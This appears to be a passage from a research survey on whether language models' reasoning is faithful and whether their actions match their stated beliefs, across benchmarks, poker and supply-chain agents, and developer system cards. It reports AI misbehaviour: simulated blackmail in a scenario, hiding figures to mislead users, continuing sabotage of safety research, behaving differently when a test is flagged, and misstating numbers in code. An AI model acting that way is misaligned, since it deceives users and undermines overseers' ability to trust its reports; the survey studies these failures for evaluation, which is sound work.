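*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts a whole flawed argument instead of a single error. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments, each supporting a specific wrong answer, and GPT-5 screened them for plausibility. This left 7,186 problems in code, mathematics, logic, tables, medical abstracts, law and the review of research papers. The researchers place the argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, so the model continues as if it had written the argument itself.

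A language model then identifies the "stance" of each part of the response, meaning the answer that part supports. There are two requirements:

- **Stance consistency:** the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer all support the same answer, or the text identifies what was wrong with an earlier part.
- **Causal influence:** after the insertion, the model's new reasoning or its final answer supports a different answer than it did before.

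The model counts as faithful on a problem if the insertion influenced it and its responses with and without the insertion are each consistent. Han and colleagues count only cases where the inserted argument opposes the model's original reasoning, since an argument for the same answer would give the model no reason to change.

Suppose a model originally recommends asking the manager. The inserted argument says that the shop owes a full refund because the customer asked on day 20, and leaves out the rule about new condition. The definitions give these results:

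| What the model writes next | Final recommendation | Consistent? | Influenced? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts the argument | full refund | yes | yes | yes |
| It points out the missing rule and returns to its original view | ask the manager | yes | no | no |
| It argues for asking the manager without mentioning the conflict | ask the manager | no | no | no |
| It accepts the argument but recommends something else | ask the manager | no | yes | no |

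A model that openly identifies the flaw in the argument gets the same score as one that silently ignores the argument, even though identifying the flaw is the best response. The score therefore partly measures how easily a flawed argument persuades the model.

Across 12 openly available reasoning models, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful by this definition. Qwen3-32B had the highest faithfulness score, at 73.3%, and Magistral Small the lowest, at 26.1%. Larger models didn't always score higher. The score rose from 42.0% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models to 73.3% for the larger, but fell from 32.1% to 27.5% between the smaller and larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Scores were lowest for code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest for law (70.2%).

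Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, and fewer came from a lack of influence. Han and colleagues suggest that in code and mathematics, a model has to fix an error to finish the problem, and often does so without saying so. This fits Jia and Mu's results on school mathematics.

Reinforcement learning may make silent repairs more common. When developers added it after training on worked examples, the score fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for one family of models and from 61.4% to 50.9% for another. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to rewarding right answers regardless of whether the reasoning is consistent. Reinforcement learning may also have made the models better at rejecting bad arguments, which would lower the score even if they rejected them openly.

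The main results leave out closed models because many companies block edits to a model's reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the flawed argument into a conversation instead, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Planted arguments have to suit each task. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, propose measures that don't. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer. They require three things of a faithful chain of thought:

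- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning is enough to predict the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- **Completeness:** the prompt adds almost nothing once you have the reasoning, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a reader who sees only the reasoning thinks "refuse" and "ask the manager" are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If the reader is 99% sure of one of them, it is about 0.08 bits. $I$ is mutual information, which here is how much also seeing the prompt would reduce that uncertainty.

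A hint breaks completeness if it changes the answer while the reasoning stays the same. But if the colleague's preference leads the model to write a full argument for refusing, the argument alone predicts the answer. The reasoning is sufficient and complete by these formulas, even though it never mentions the colleague.

Program traces can have the opposite problem. For example, a program's last line might double a total of 10 to output 20. If that line appears in the prompt but not in the trace, a model that uses its trace properly still needs the prompt to get from 10 to 20, so its trace looks incomplete.

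Jia and colleagues estimate completeness and necessity in two ways. One is to block the model's access to the prompt or to the reasoning while it answers, and measure how much its predicted answer shifts. The other uses gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change at each position in the text would affect the answer. If $g_t$ is the sensitivity at position $t$, the shares for the prompt and the reasoning are

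$$\frac{\sum_{t\in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_{t\in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

A high share for the prompt suggests a shortcut, and a high share for the reasoning suggests that the model uses it.

The researchers tested the measures on two models whose answers had changed because of a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but blocking access to the reasoning to test its necessity gave the opposite ranking. Agreement on two models is weak support for any of the measures, because a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time.

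Training can make models disclose hints more often. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues let only the reasoning text contribute directly to updates to the model's parameters. The trained model followed wrong hints about as often as a normally trained one, but its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of those cases. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that lets another model predict what the answer would have been without the hint. This raised a score for detecting the influence of hints by 35 points. The improvement didn't carry over to hints against an answer, and for more general changes to the question, prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points.

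### Dependence on the steps an argument needs

An answer can depend on the text but on the wrong part of it. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* compares the earlier steps that influence each new step with the ones it logically needs, as identified by a language model. For a step $A_i$, let $S_i$ be the earlier steps it needs, $O_i$ the other earlier steps and $q$ the question. In simplified form, the unfaithful share is

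$$U_i = \frac{I(A_i; O_i \mid q, S_i)}{I(A_i; O_i \mid q, S_i) + I(A_i; S_i \mid q)}$$

If the needed steps provide 0.8 bits of information about the new step and the other steps add 0.2, the unfaithful share is 20%. In the refund case, if a remark about the brand of headphones influenced the final recommendation, that influence would add to the unfaithful share.

To test the score, the researchers told a Qwen model that an expert agreed with its original answer and that it should not mention this. The unfaithful share for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder one. The changes are small, perhaps because the formula takes the question as given and so measures direct reliance on a hint only indirectly. The score also wasn't consistently related to whether the answer was right, so it can't replace a check for errors.

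### Edited text and resampled text

An edited passage may be something the model would never write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters, using a simulated scenario where reasoning models sometimes blackmail a person by threatening to reveal an affair. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. They wrote some of these by hand or took them from other responses. They got the rest by resampling, which meant having the model continue from the same point many times and picking continuations with the intended meaning.

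Handwritten sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, while some resampled sentences eliminated it. The models often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that didn't fit their own reasoning. Edits can therefore make a model seem less dependent on its reasoning text than it is.

They can also have the opposite effect, according to *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026). In its experiments, small Qwen models looked up a chain of made-up facts and wrote down each result. Editing one result changed the larger model's answer to the one the edit implied in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the model's internal activity at that step, while leaving the text alone, changed the answer as predicted in only 76.9%.

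They conclude that text edits overstate dependence, but the internal method may understate it. Even when they applied that method to the underlying fact in the prompt, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases.

If a sentence is deleted, the model may write the same thing again later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to whether the model chose blackmail. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

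Resampling also helps explain how hints work. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that didn't mention the hint, and gave the same model increasingly long portions of it without the hint. The model became more likely to choose the hinted answer as the portions got longer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". The text affected the answer, but it didn't show why the model had argued that way.

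Resampling can test only text that the model is reasonably likely to write. To see what a model does with a false total of 11, a tester would have to wait for it to write 11, which a strong model may never do on a short program. Jia and Mu point out that in practice a model may also receive false statements from search results, other software or an attacker, and editing the text is a fair test of how it handles them.

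### Judged and actual importance

Resampling can also measure how much each step matters. *Thought Anchors* (2025) used it to estimate a sentence's effect on later sentences as well as on the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader could identify the important steps from the text alone. They define the importance of a step $a$ after earlier text $s$ as

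$$\Pr(\text{same final answer} \mid s, a) - \Pr(\text{same final answer} \mid s)$$

and estimate each probability from 50 continuations.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, and the two remarks look equally important on the page. The first did not change its chance of reaching its eventual answer. In the second, it questioned the position of a particular point and found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

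Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes this probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of a small Qwen model's steps on mathematics problems were consequential. When language models judged which steps these were, the best one without special training scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given random error in the measurements. Trained judges reached roughly half that limit when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% of it when the answer was right.

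The researchers also asked the Qwen model who was in the wrong in 100 personal conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of its responses had at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. The model could see the hint throughout, so it tended to reach the suggested answer from any point. Macar and colleagues found a more gradual influence, but they had removed the hint, so only the text could lead the model to the suggested answer.

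A step can have no importance by this measure and still be necessary. If a model tracing the even-number function always writes a total of 10, writing it doesn't change the chance that the output is 20, because every continuation would have included it anyway. The model may still use that 10 to calculate the output, which can be tested by changing it to 11 and checking whether the output changes.

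## Agents that state their figures and then act

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as placing an order or making a move in a game. If an agent states some numbers and a rule before it acts, its response is almost as easy to check as a program trace. The numbers are the state, and a few lines of code can apply the rule to them. This check doesn't need a language model, whereas most formats for rewriting prose as separate steps need one to judge some of the steps. An agent can also make an additional kind of error, which is to state one decision and carry out another.

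### Two numbers, a rule and a move

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against copies of themselves. On each turn, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise it. In the main test, the model writes four labeled lines and then its move:

1. Its chance of winning the hand.
2. The pot odds, which are the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call.
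3. The rule for choosing a move.
4. Its decision.

The pot odds are the chance of winning at which calling breaks even. If the pot holds $b$ chips, calling costs $c$, and the player wins with probability $e$, the average profit from calling is

$$e(b+c) - c$$

if nobody bets again. This is positive when $e$ is greater than $c/(b+c)$. With 50 chips in the pot and 10 to call, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, so calling beats folding if the player wins more than one time in six.

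As code, the rule is:

```python
def decide(chance, pot_odds):
    if chance < pot_odds:
        return "fold"
    if chance > pot_odds + 0.05:
        return "raise"
    return "call"
```

A tester can check coherence by running this function on the model's figures and comparing the result with the model's stated decision. The tester can then compare that decision with the move. The first comparison tests the link Wang calls "reasoning to conclusion", and the second tests the link Wang calls "conclusion to action". The prompt supplies the rule and tells the model to write it out, although Wang describes the rule as the model's own.

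### Reading the decision from a tag

The link from conclusion to action looked weak at first. Wang searched the models' free text for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call", took the last match as the conclusion, and compared it with the move. Then Wang read the conclusion from the labeled decision line instead:

| Model | Mismatch using phrases (%) | Responses with a readable phrase (%) | Mismatch using the label (%) | Responses with a readable label (%) |
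|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4 | 51 | 0.7 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0 | 76 | 1.8 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to measure | 0.7 | 1.4 | 62 |

Most of the apparent mismatch came from the search. A player who writes "Raising is best here, though against a tighter opponent I should call" has decided to raise, but the search would return "call".

Haiku's two figures aren't strictly comparable. Judging by the confidence intervals, the 26.4% probably comes from about 200 responses to an ordinary step-by-step prompt, and the 0.7% from about 1,900 responses in the four-line format. For Flash-Lite, both figures seem to come from the same set of responses, and the drop is nearly as large, so the conclusion still holds.

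The low rates are also less impressive than they seem, because the decision line comes just before the move and the model only has to repeat one word. But the result is a reason for caution about any coherence test that relies on guessing a conclusion from prose, since errors in reading the text can look like incoherence in the model.

### Decisions that contradict the rule

The link from reasoning to conclusion was weaker. Haiku made 1,928 decisions with readable lines, and Wang compared each with a reference move. To get the reference, a program estimated the true chance of winning from 500 simulated deals and applied essentially the same rule. Haiku's decision differed in 731 cases, and 653 of those had all four lines intact:

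| Explanation | Share of the 653 errors (%) |
|---|---|
| The stated chance of winning was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8 |
| The figures were plausible, but the decision contradicted the rule | 33.4 |
| The case was close to a threshold | 28.8 |

The middle row contains 218 decisions, or 11.3% of all those with readable lines. Wang says this breakdown doesn't depend on the reference being right. That is true of each contradiction, but not of the shares, because Wang sorted only the decisions that differed from the reference. The count therefore omits any decision that broke the rule but happened to match the reference. To get a full coherence rate, a tester would have to apply the rule to every pair of stated figures, including the inaccurate ones.

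In 99.5% of the 218 contradictions, the rule required a raise and the model made a more cautious move. Wang argues that a model that was bad at comparing numbers would make errors in both directions. However, raising is the boldest move, so any error when the rule requires a raise must be a cautious one. The rule may also require a raise very often. When a player can stay in for free, the pot odds are 0, and the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. It's hard to tell how surprising the 99.5% is without knowing how often the rule required each move.

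The size of the contradictions is better evidence that they weren't arithmetic slips. The stated chance of winning exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, and by more than 0.10 in 72% of cases.

DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, contradicted the rule in only 3.1% of its readable decisions. Most of its errors came from poor estimates or close cases.

### 0.42 against 0.167

In one of Wang's examples, Haiku gives its chance of winning as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167. The threshold for raising is 0.217, so Haiku should raise under the rule. Haiku calls instead and explains that its hand is only marginal against several opponents.

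This could be good judgment, because the rule is crude. Pot odds show whether calling is better than folding, but not whether raising is better than calling. Suppose the player raises by one chip and $k$ opponents all match it. The average profit on the extra chips is

$$e(k+1) - 1$$

With a 0.42 chance of winning, the player loses 0.16 chips on average against one opponent and gains 0.26 against two. The rule would require a raise in both cases. The chance of winning can also fall after a raise, because the opponents who stay in tend to have better hands. The rule includes neither the number of opponents nor their likely responses. Haiku's explanation at least mentions a relevant factor, although the simple calculation favors raising against several opponents.

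I think this is a fault in the written argument, but not necessarily in the play. A reader of Haiku's first three lines would expect a raise. The rule allows no exceptions, unlike the shop's refund policy in the earlier example. If it had included an exception for marginal hands against several opponents, the same call would have been coherent.

To see how many of the contradictions came from Haiku using its own discretion, Wang told it to apply the rule mechanically and to raise whenever the rule required it, even with a weak-looking hand. Contradictions fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. So about half of the contradictions were overrides that Haiku could stop making when told to. The rest are harder to defend as judgment calls, since the prompt had ruled those out. The higher agreement doesn't show that Haiku played better poker,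 because the reference uses the same crude rule.

A similar problem affects another of Wang's results. Haiku agreed with the reference 54.6% of the time when the prompt gave it a pot-odds rule but didn't ask for working, and 61.0% of the time when the prompt asked it to think step by step but gave no rule. Wang concludes that supplying the rule doesn't reliably help. But that version of the rule allowed either a call or a raise whenever the chance of winning exceeded the pot odds, so a call with a 0.42 chance of winning and pot odds of 0.167 would have followed the prompt and still counted as an error.

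### A score of infinity that loses to 1.47

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, had a model write out the rule itself. Google's Gemma 2 27B faced a set of buttons, each of which paid random rewards around an unknown average, and it had 50 presses to collect as much as it could. The prompt told it to follow a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound), which scores each button as

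$$\text{average reward so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the player has pressed that button and $t$ is the number of the current step. The second term is a bonus for buttons that the player hasn't tried much, and it counts as infinite for a button that the player has never pressed. The model had to write down the algorithm, calculate the scores and press the button with the highest one.

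In one example, the model wrote these values:

| Button | Presses | Average reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Green | 7 | 0.92 | 1.47 |
| All others | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The model then stated that green had the highest score and pressed it. The finite scores are also wrong, since the model's own averages give 1.58 and 1.75, but correcting them would not change the ranking because any finite score is lower than infinity. The model later acknowledged that the untried buttons had priority, but said green's score was high enough to justify another try. The contradiction is in the model's own text, so it is not a parsing error.

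Schmied and colleagues report that, across 64 games, the model correctly identified the highest-scoring button in 87% of its calculations. It nevertheless made the "greedy" choice (the best of the buttons it had already tried) in 58% of cases and the optimal choice in only 21%. These seem to be shares of all decisions, because their row of results adds up to 87%. If so, about two thirds of the correct calculations led to a greedy choice and about a quarter led to the optimal one.

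The problem may be mostly with untried buttons. In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues made the model press every button once before choosing freely, and its results came close to those of the UCB algorithm. So the model could choose well among options with known rewards, at least when it wasn't asked to calculate scores.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of failure the "knowing-doing gap" and describes models that can write a correct algorithm in Python but don't follow it when they solve the problem themselves. Having an interpreter run the algorithm avoids this. That would clearly improve play in the button game, but in poker it would make the player raise every time the figures were 0.42 against 0.167, even when there was a good reason to call.

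### What a correct diagnosis is worth

Most real decisions don't come with a rule that fixes the right action, so *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) measures how much money an agent loses compared with a good decision-maker who has the same information. The agent manages orders for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden problems can arise, such as port congestion, a failing supplier or a change in demand, and the agent sees only noisy signs of them. Each week it must place an order and write down its reasons. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

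Deb and Krishnan compare the agent's total cost with the costs of two programs. A simple one orders up to a fixed stock level each week and ignores all the warning signs. A more sophisticated one updates the probability of each hidden problem from the same weekly reports that the agent sees, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest action. The skill score is

$$\frac{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{simple}} - C_{\text{sophisticated}}}$$

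In one scenario the simple program spent $9,101, the sophisticated one $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. These are the results for 50 scenarios:

| Model | Hidden problems named (%) | Average skill score | Shortages in weeks with a correctly named problem (%) | Shortages in weeks with an unnamed problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 0.62 | 26 | 14 |
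| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0.49 | 34 | 19 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | −0.13 | 24 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | −0.23 | 26 | 11 |

The models were about equally good at noticing problems but differed greatly in the losses their decisions caused. Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a program that ignored every warning sign.

The shortage figures are harder to interpret. In scenarios with long disruptions, 34–43% of the weeks in which a model correctly named a problem still ended in a shortage. But shortages were more common in those weeks than in weeks when the model missed the problem, probably because severe problems are easier to notice. Some shortages also resulted from orders placed weeks earlier. Deb and Krishnan point out both issues and don't use this rate to rank the models.

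Models lost money by doing too much as well as too little. During a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight, and ordered 80 more units, although it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the scenarios with a spike in freight prices, it never fixed its freight rate, though it mentioned the spikes in its reasons.

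Deb and Krishnan place the failure between a correct belief and the action, but one of their examples suggests that it can happen earlier. Claude noticed that the port was congested but ordered nothing, because it had 104 units in transit and counted them as four to five weeks of supply. It later ran out of stock. The decision follows from the reasoning, but the reasoning wrongly treated units stuck behind the congested port as if they would arrive on time. The response would pass a coherence check on the last step but would rightly lose points on the skill score.

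A model can also name a problem correctly without knowing what to order, because the right order depends on how long the problem will last. The sophisticated program knows the true probabilities of each disruption starting and ending, while the models get only a description in words. The models may have lost some of the money because they lacked this information. Deb and Krishnan also ran each model only once per scenario, so the individual scores are uncertain.

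### Beliefs measured apart from the action

Other researchers estimate what a model believes separately and compare that with what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They trained classifiers to estimate from the model's internal activity where it believed it was. They also fitted a model of how much it valued each position, using its own choices. If $q$ is the estimated belief, $g(s,a)$ the value of the position that action $a$ leads to from state $s$, and $a_0$ the action taken, the gap is

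$$\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[g(s,a_0)\right]$$

Suppose the model thinks there is an 80% chance that it is in a place where going up is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and a 20% chance that it is in a place where those values are reversed. Going up is then worth 0.8 on average and going right 0.2, so going right is worth 0.6 less.

The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though the classifiers became less certain about its position. So reasoning seemed to bring the model's actions closer to its beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. But the fitted values predicted only 29.2% of the immediate actions and 45.2% of the later ones, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so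 some of the drop in the gap could reflect a better fit.

In a more direct example, the model walked into a wall in three decisions, but correctly said that the way was blocked when Okcu and colleagues asked about the same positions in separate runs. They chose these cases because the model had failed, so the cases show that such contradictions happen but not how often. The model may also have worked out that the way was blocked only because it was asked.

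The same problem limits *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026), which tested three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. After each move, a separate prompt asked the model what it believed about its opponent's hidden cards or position. A program then worked out the best moves given that belief. In situations where a model's moves depended on what it saw, Qwen's moves matched the best moves for its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's 4 points less often. The move and belief prompts described the opponent differently, so Kingston and colleagues claim only that the outputs were inconsistent, not that the models failed to act on their beliefs.

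Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, estimated what three models believed about an opponent's strategy in repeated games with two possible moves. They calculated that the best move given that belief would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That counts gains of any size, so a more informative figure is that Llama 3.1 70B's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random moves. Part of the reason was a preference for whichever move was labeled "A". The prompt also told the models to answer with a single letter, so they could not work out the payoffs in writing.

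These designs support different conclusions:

| Study | Source of the belief or figures | What determines the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | The same response as the action | A rule in the prompt |
| Schmied and colleagues | The same response as the action | Scores that the model calculates |
| Deb and Krishnan | The same response as the action | Simulated costs |
| Okcu and colleagues | Internal activity or separate questions | Values fitted to the model's choices |
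| Kingston and colleagues | A separate question after the action | The best move given the stated belief |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Internal activity or a separate question | The best move given the belief |

Only the poker and button experiments can show that an action contradicts a rule and figures stated in the same response. But each used one type of game and fairly small or old models, and the prompts specified exactly what the models should write.

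A mismatch with the best action also isn't always a fault. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that a stated belief can explain an agent's behavior even if the agent doesn't choose the best action every time. The agent might act with some randomness, have preferences that the tester can't see, or guard against bad outcomes. Haiku might have played cautiously for the last reason.

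### Whether stronger models do better

More capable models seem to be more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models about the same cases in 16 ways, including whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and gave a probability threshold, the costs of each mistake or the terms of a bet. For example, if missing the disease is twice as bad as testing a healthy patient, the model should recommend a test when

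$$2p > 1 - p$$

which means when the probability $p$ of disease is above one third.

Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate a single degree of belief for each case, then used that estimate to predict the model's other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. But they asked the questions separately, as REval does, so a model could score well by judging each patient afresh from the same medical details, without deriving its decision from its stated probability.

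Reasoning can close the gap between what a model says and what it does on some tasks but not others. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which software tools a task required, then recorded which tools they used to do it. On tasks that needed outside tools, the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B scored 98.7% for naming the right tools but only 57.3% for using them, while the reasoning version scored 97.7% and 97.2%. But on tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5, also a reasoning model, scored 94.2% for its judgments and 58.5% for its behavior, so it often called tools it had said it didn't need.

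## What developers and outside testers report about deployed models

Most of the experiments so far used small or older models. Much of the evidence about the models people use every day comes from system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that developers publish with new models. Some system cards include clear cases of answers that contradict the model's reasoning, but they include little information about how common such cases are.

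### 24 in the working, 48 in the answer

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a transcript in which the model calculates the area of a triangle, $S$. It reaches the equation

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$$

and multiplies both sides by −2, which gives 24. But it keeps writing that the answer is 48. It calls this an accident, corrects itself, writes 48 again, and concludes that a demon has possessed it. Its final response derives 24 in one sentence and gives the area as 48 cm² in the next.

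Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems that were labeled with the wrong answer in training. Here the correct answer is 24, but training had rewarded the model more for 48.

Anthropic's researchers then looked inside the model for signs of a memorized answer. They traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature, a pattern of internal activity that pushes the model toward writing that number. The feature was already active while the model read the problem statement, before it had calculated anything. An activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, included "the standard answer is 48" in its description of one token of the problem statement.

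Both results fit a memorized answer much better than an arithmetic slip, which wouldn't show up before the arithmetic began, but they come from a single transcript. A further test would be to change the numbers in the problem so that the right answer is, say, 30. If the model still wrote 48, that number could hardly have come from the new calculation.

In some of these episodes, the researchers also found features related to panic, frustration and apologies for typing errors. The panic feature would make a poor detector of thrashing, because it was also active in many long chains of thought that showed no sign of distress.

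A coherence check would easily catch the final response. A tester could solve the model's own equation, get 24, and compare it with the model's answer of 48. Ordinary scoring would mark 48 as correct because the answer label is faulty, but the coherence check doesn't use the label. Repeated failures on one training problem could even lead the developer to the bad label.

The full chain of thought is harder to check because it also contains the line "S = 48", and a tester who resumed from that line would find nothing wrong.

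Anthropic didn't observe distressed behavior of this kind in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. This is reassuring about visible distress but less so about memorized answers in general, since a model could give one without showing distress.

### Private conclusions and different answers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, also reports how often the model repeatedly reversed its answer during training. The share of sampled episodes with ten or more reversals never exceeded 4%, while for the earlier Opus 4.8 it exceeded 10% early in the same stage of training. In one episode, Opus 5 switched 30 times between 1/3 and 2/5 on a probability problem because it had found two defensible answers. This shows indecision but not necessarily incoherence, since each answer may follow from a different reading of the problem.

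Other cases are closer to answer thrashing. Anthropic used language models to summarize about 1.5 million training episodes and to read about 400 of them in full, and people checked the notable claims. The clearest concerning pattern was a confident answer that the reasoning couldn't support. In a puzzle about folding a cube, the model guessed B in its private reasoning because B seemed to be the usual answer. The explanation it gave the user was that only one option kept the diagonals in the right orientation. A check that only compares the private conclusion with the final answer would pass this response because both are B, even though the model never did the analysis it described.

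More rarely, the model's final answer differed from the conclusion in its private reasoning. When asked how likely some code was to compile, the model repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning, then answered 0.82. Most of these cases involved estimates or reading values from figures, and the difference was often small. A tester would have to decide how large a difference counts as a mismatch. Having the model answer many times from the same reasoning would also help show whether 0.82 was a rare random choice or a regular shift. Anthropic gives no rate for these mismatches.

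It does give one for a related problem, answers that mislead the user about the calculation behind them. In one multiple-choice question about a company's working capital, the model calculated

$$5{,}700 - 2{,}400 = 3{,}300$$

but 3,300 wasn't among the options. It tried to guess the answer key and chose 3,600. Its reasoning noted that showing the 2,400 would make this choice inconsistent, so it left that total out of its explanation. The user saw a correct formula in words, followed by the wrong result.

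Anthropic found cases at least this serious in under 0.01% of monitored completions, which came from internal use and some evaluations. This figure doesn't measure how often answers contradict the reasoning, because it leaves out milder cases and any the monitoring missed, and many of the monitored completions may not have involved a calculation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, came closest to measuring such a rate. It tested Claude models as research agents, with full access to their chains of thought. In one test, the model had to continue a task in which its earlier steps, supplied by the testers, had already compromised safety research. Anthropic published the results:

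| Model | Actively continued the sabotage (%) | Reasoning and output differed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6 | 15.6 |

Discrepancies in Opus 4.8 were almost seven times as common as active sabotage, so if both columns cover the same responses, most discrepancies did not involve active sabotage. The published summary doesn't define a discrepancy, so it's hard to tell what the rest were. The percentages apply only to this unusual situation.

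Models may also behave differently in tests. The institute found that all of these models could tell its evaluations from real use when asked. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task, but in 7% when one added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

In some solutions from the same tests, Fable 5.2 claimed to use numbers slightly different from the ones in its code, and the difference affected what the code did. peralice at first assumed that the automated grader had raised false alarms, because the model's account sounded honest. A tester could check such a claim by putting the stated numbers into the code, running both versions through an interpreter and comparing the results. The findings are tentative, based on a couple of days of work, and don't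 show how often the model made these false statements.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a measure that Anthropic added in its November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The measure is based on the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript, and a language model then scores from 1 to 10 how clearly a hidden state, such as awareness of being tested, is connected to what Mythos does. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher. The measure could reveal influences that the written reasoning leaves out, but it doesn't test whether the answer follows from that reasoning.

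None of these figures, then, is a general rate at which a deployed model's answers contradict its reasoning.

### What outsiders can see

How much a tester can check depends on how much of the model's reasoning they can see. In the working-capital question, for example, a tester with the full reasoning can compare the 3,300 with the 3,600, but the final response alone gives only a formula in words and a result, without one of the numbers needed to recalculate it.

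A summary of the reasoning falls in between. It may or may not include the 3,300, and if its number differs from the answer's, the summary itself could be wrong. A tester would need the original reasoning to find out.

Anyone can run an open model, such as those in the Llama and Qwen families, and read everything it writes. Users of closed products often see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. The UK institute had full access to Claude's reasoning, while the public sees only the excerpts that Anthropic chooses to publish. Those excerpts can show that a failure happens, but not how often.

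Anthropic's "unfaithful thinking" score measures whether a model's reasoning would importantly surprise someone who had seen only the final output. Opus 5 did better on this score than Opus 4.8 across about 3,200 simulated investigations, but its reasoning was harder to follow.

This score depends on how much a reader would be surprised, so it differs from both coherence and faithfulness in the sense used for program traces. The small change from 0.85 to 0.82 might not surprise a reader much, even though the answer contradicts the reasoning. A hidden motive could be very surprising even if the answer follows from it perfectly. Anthropic also has a separate score for "coherence between actions and views", which compares how a model describes itself, especially on ethical questions, with how it behaves.

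### Reasoning and answers in six languages

With open models, researchers can measure mismatches on a large scale. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, gave six Llama and Qwen models multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and government, in six languages. Their method resembles resuming a program from the model's own state:

1. The model reasons in the language of the question and chooses an answer.
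2. Another model translates the response into English.
3. The researchers remove the final answer.
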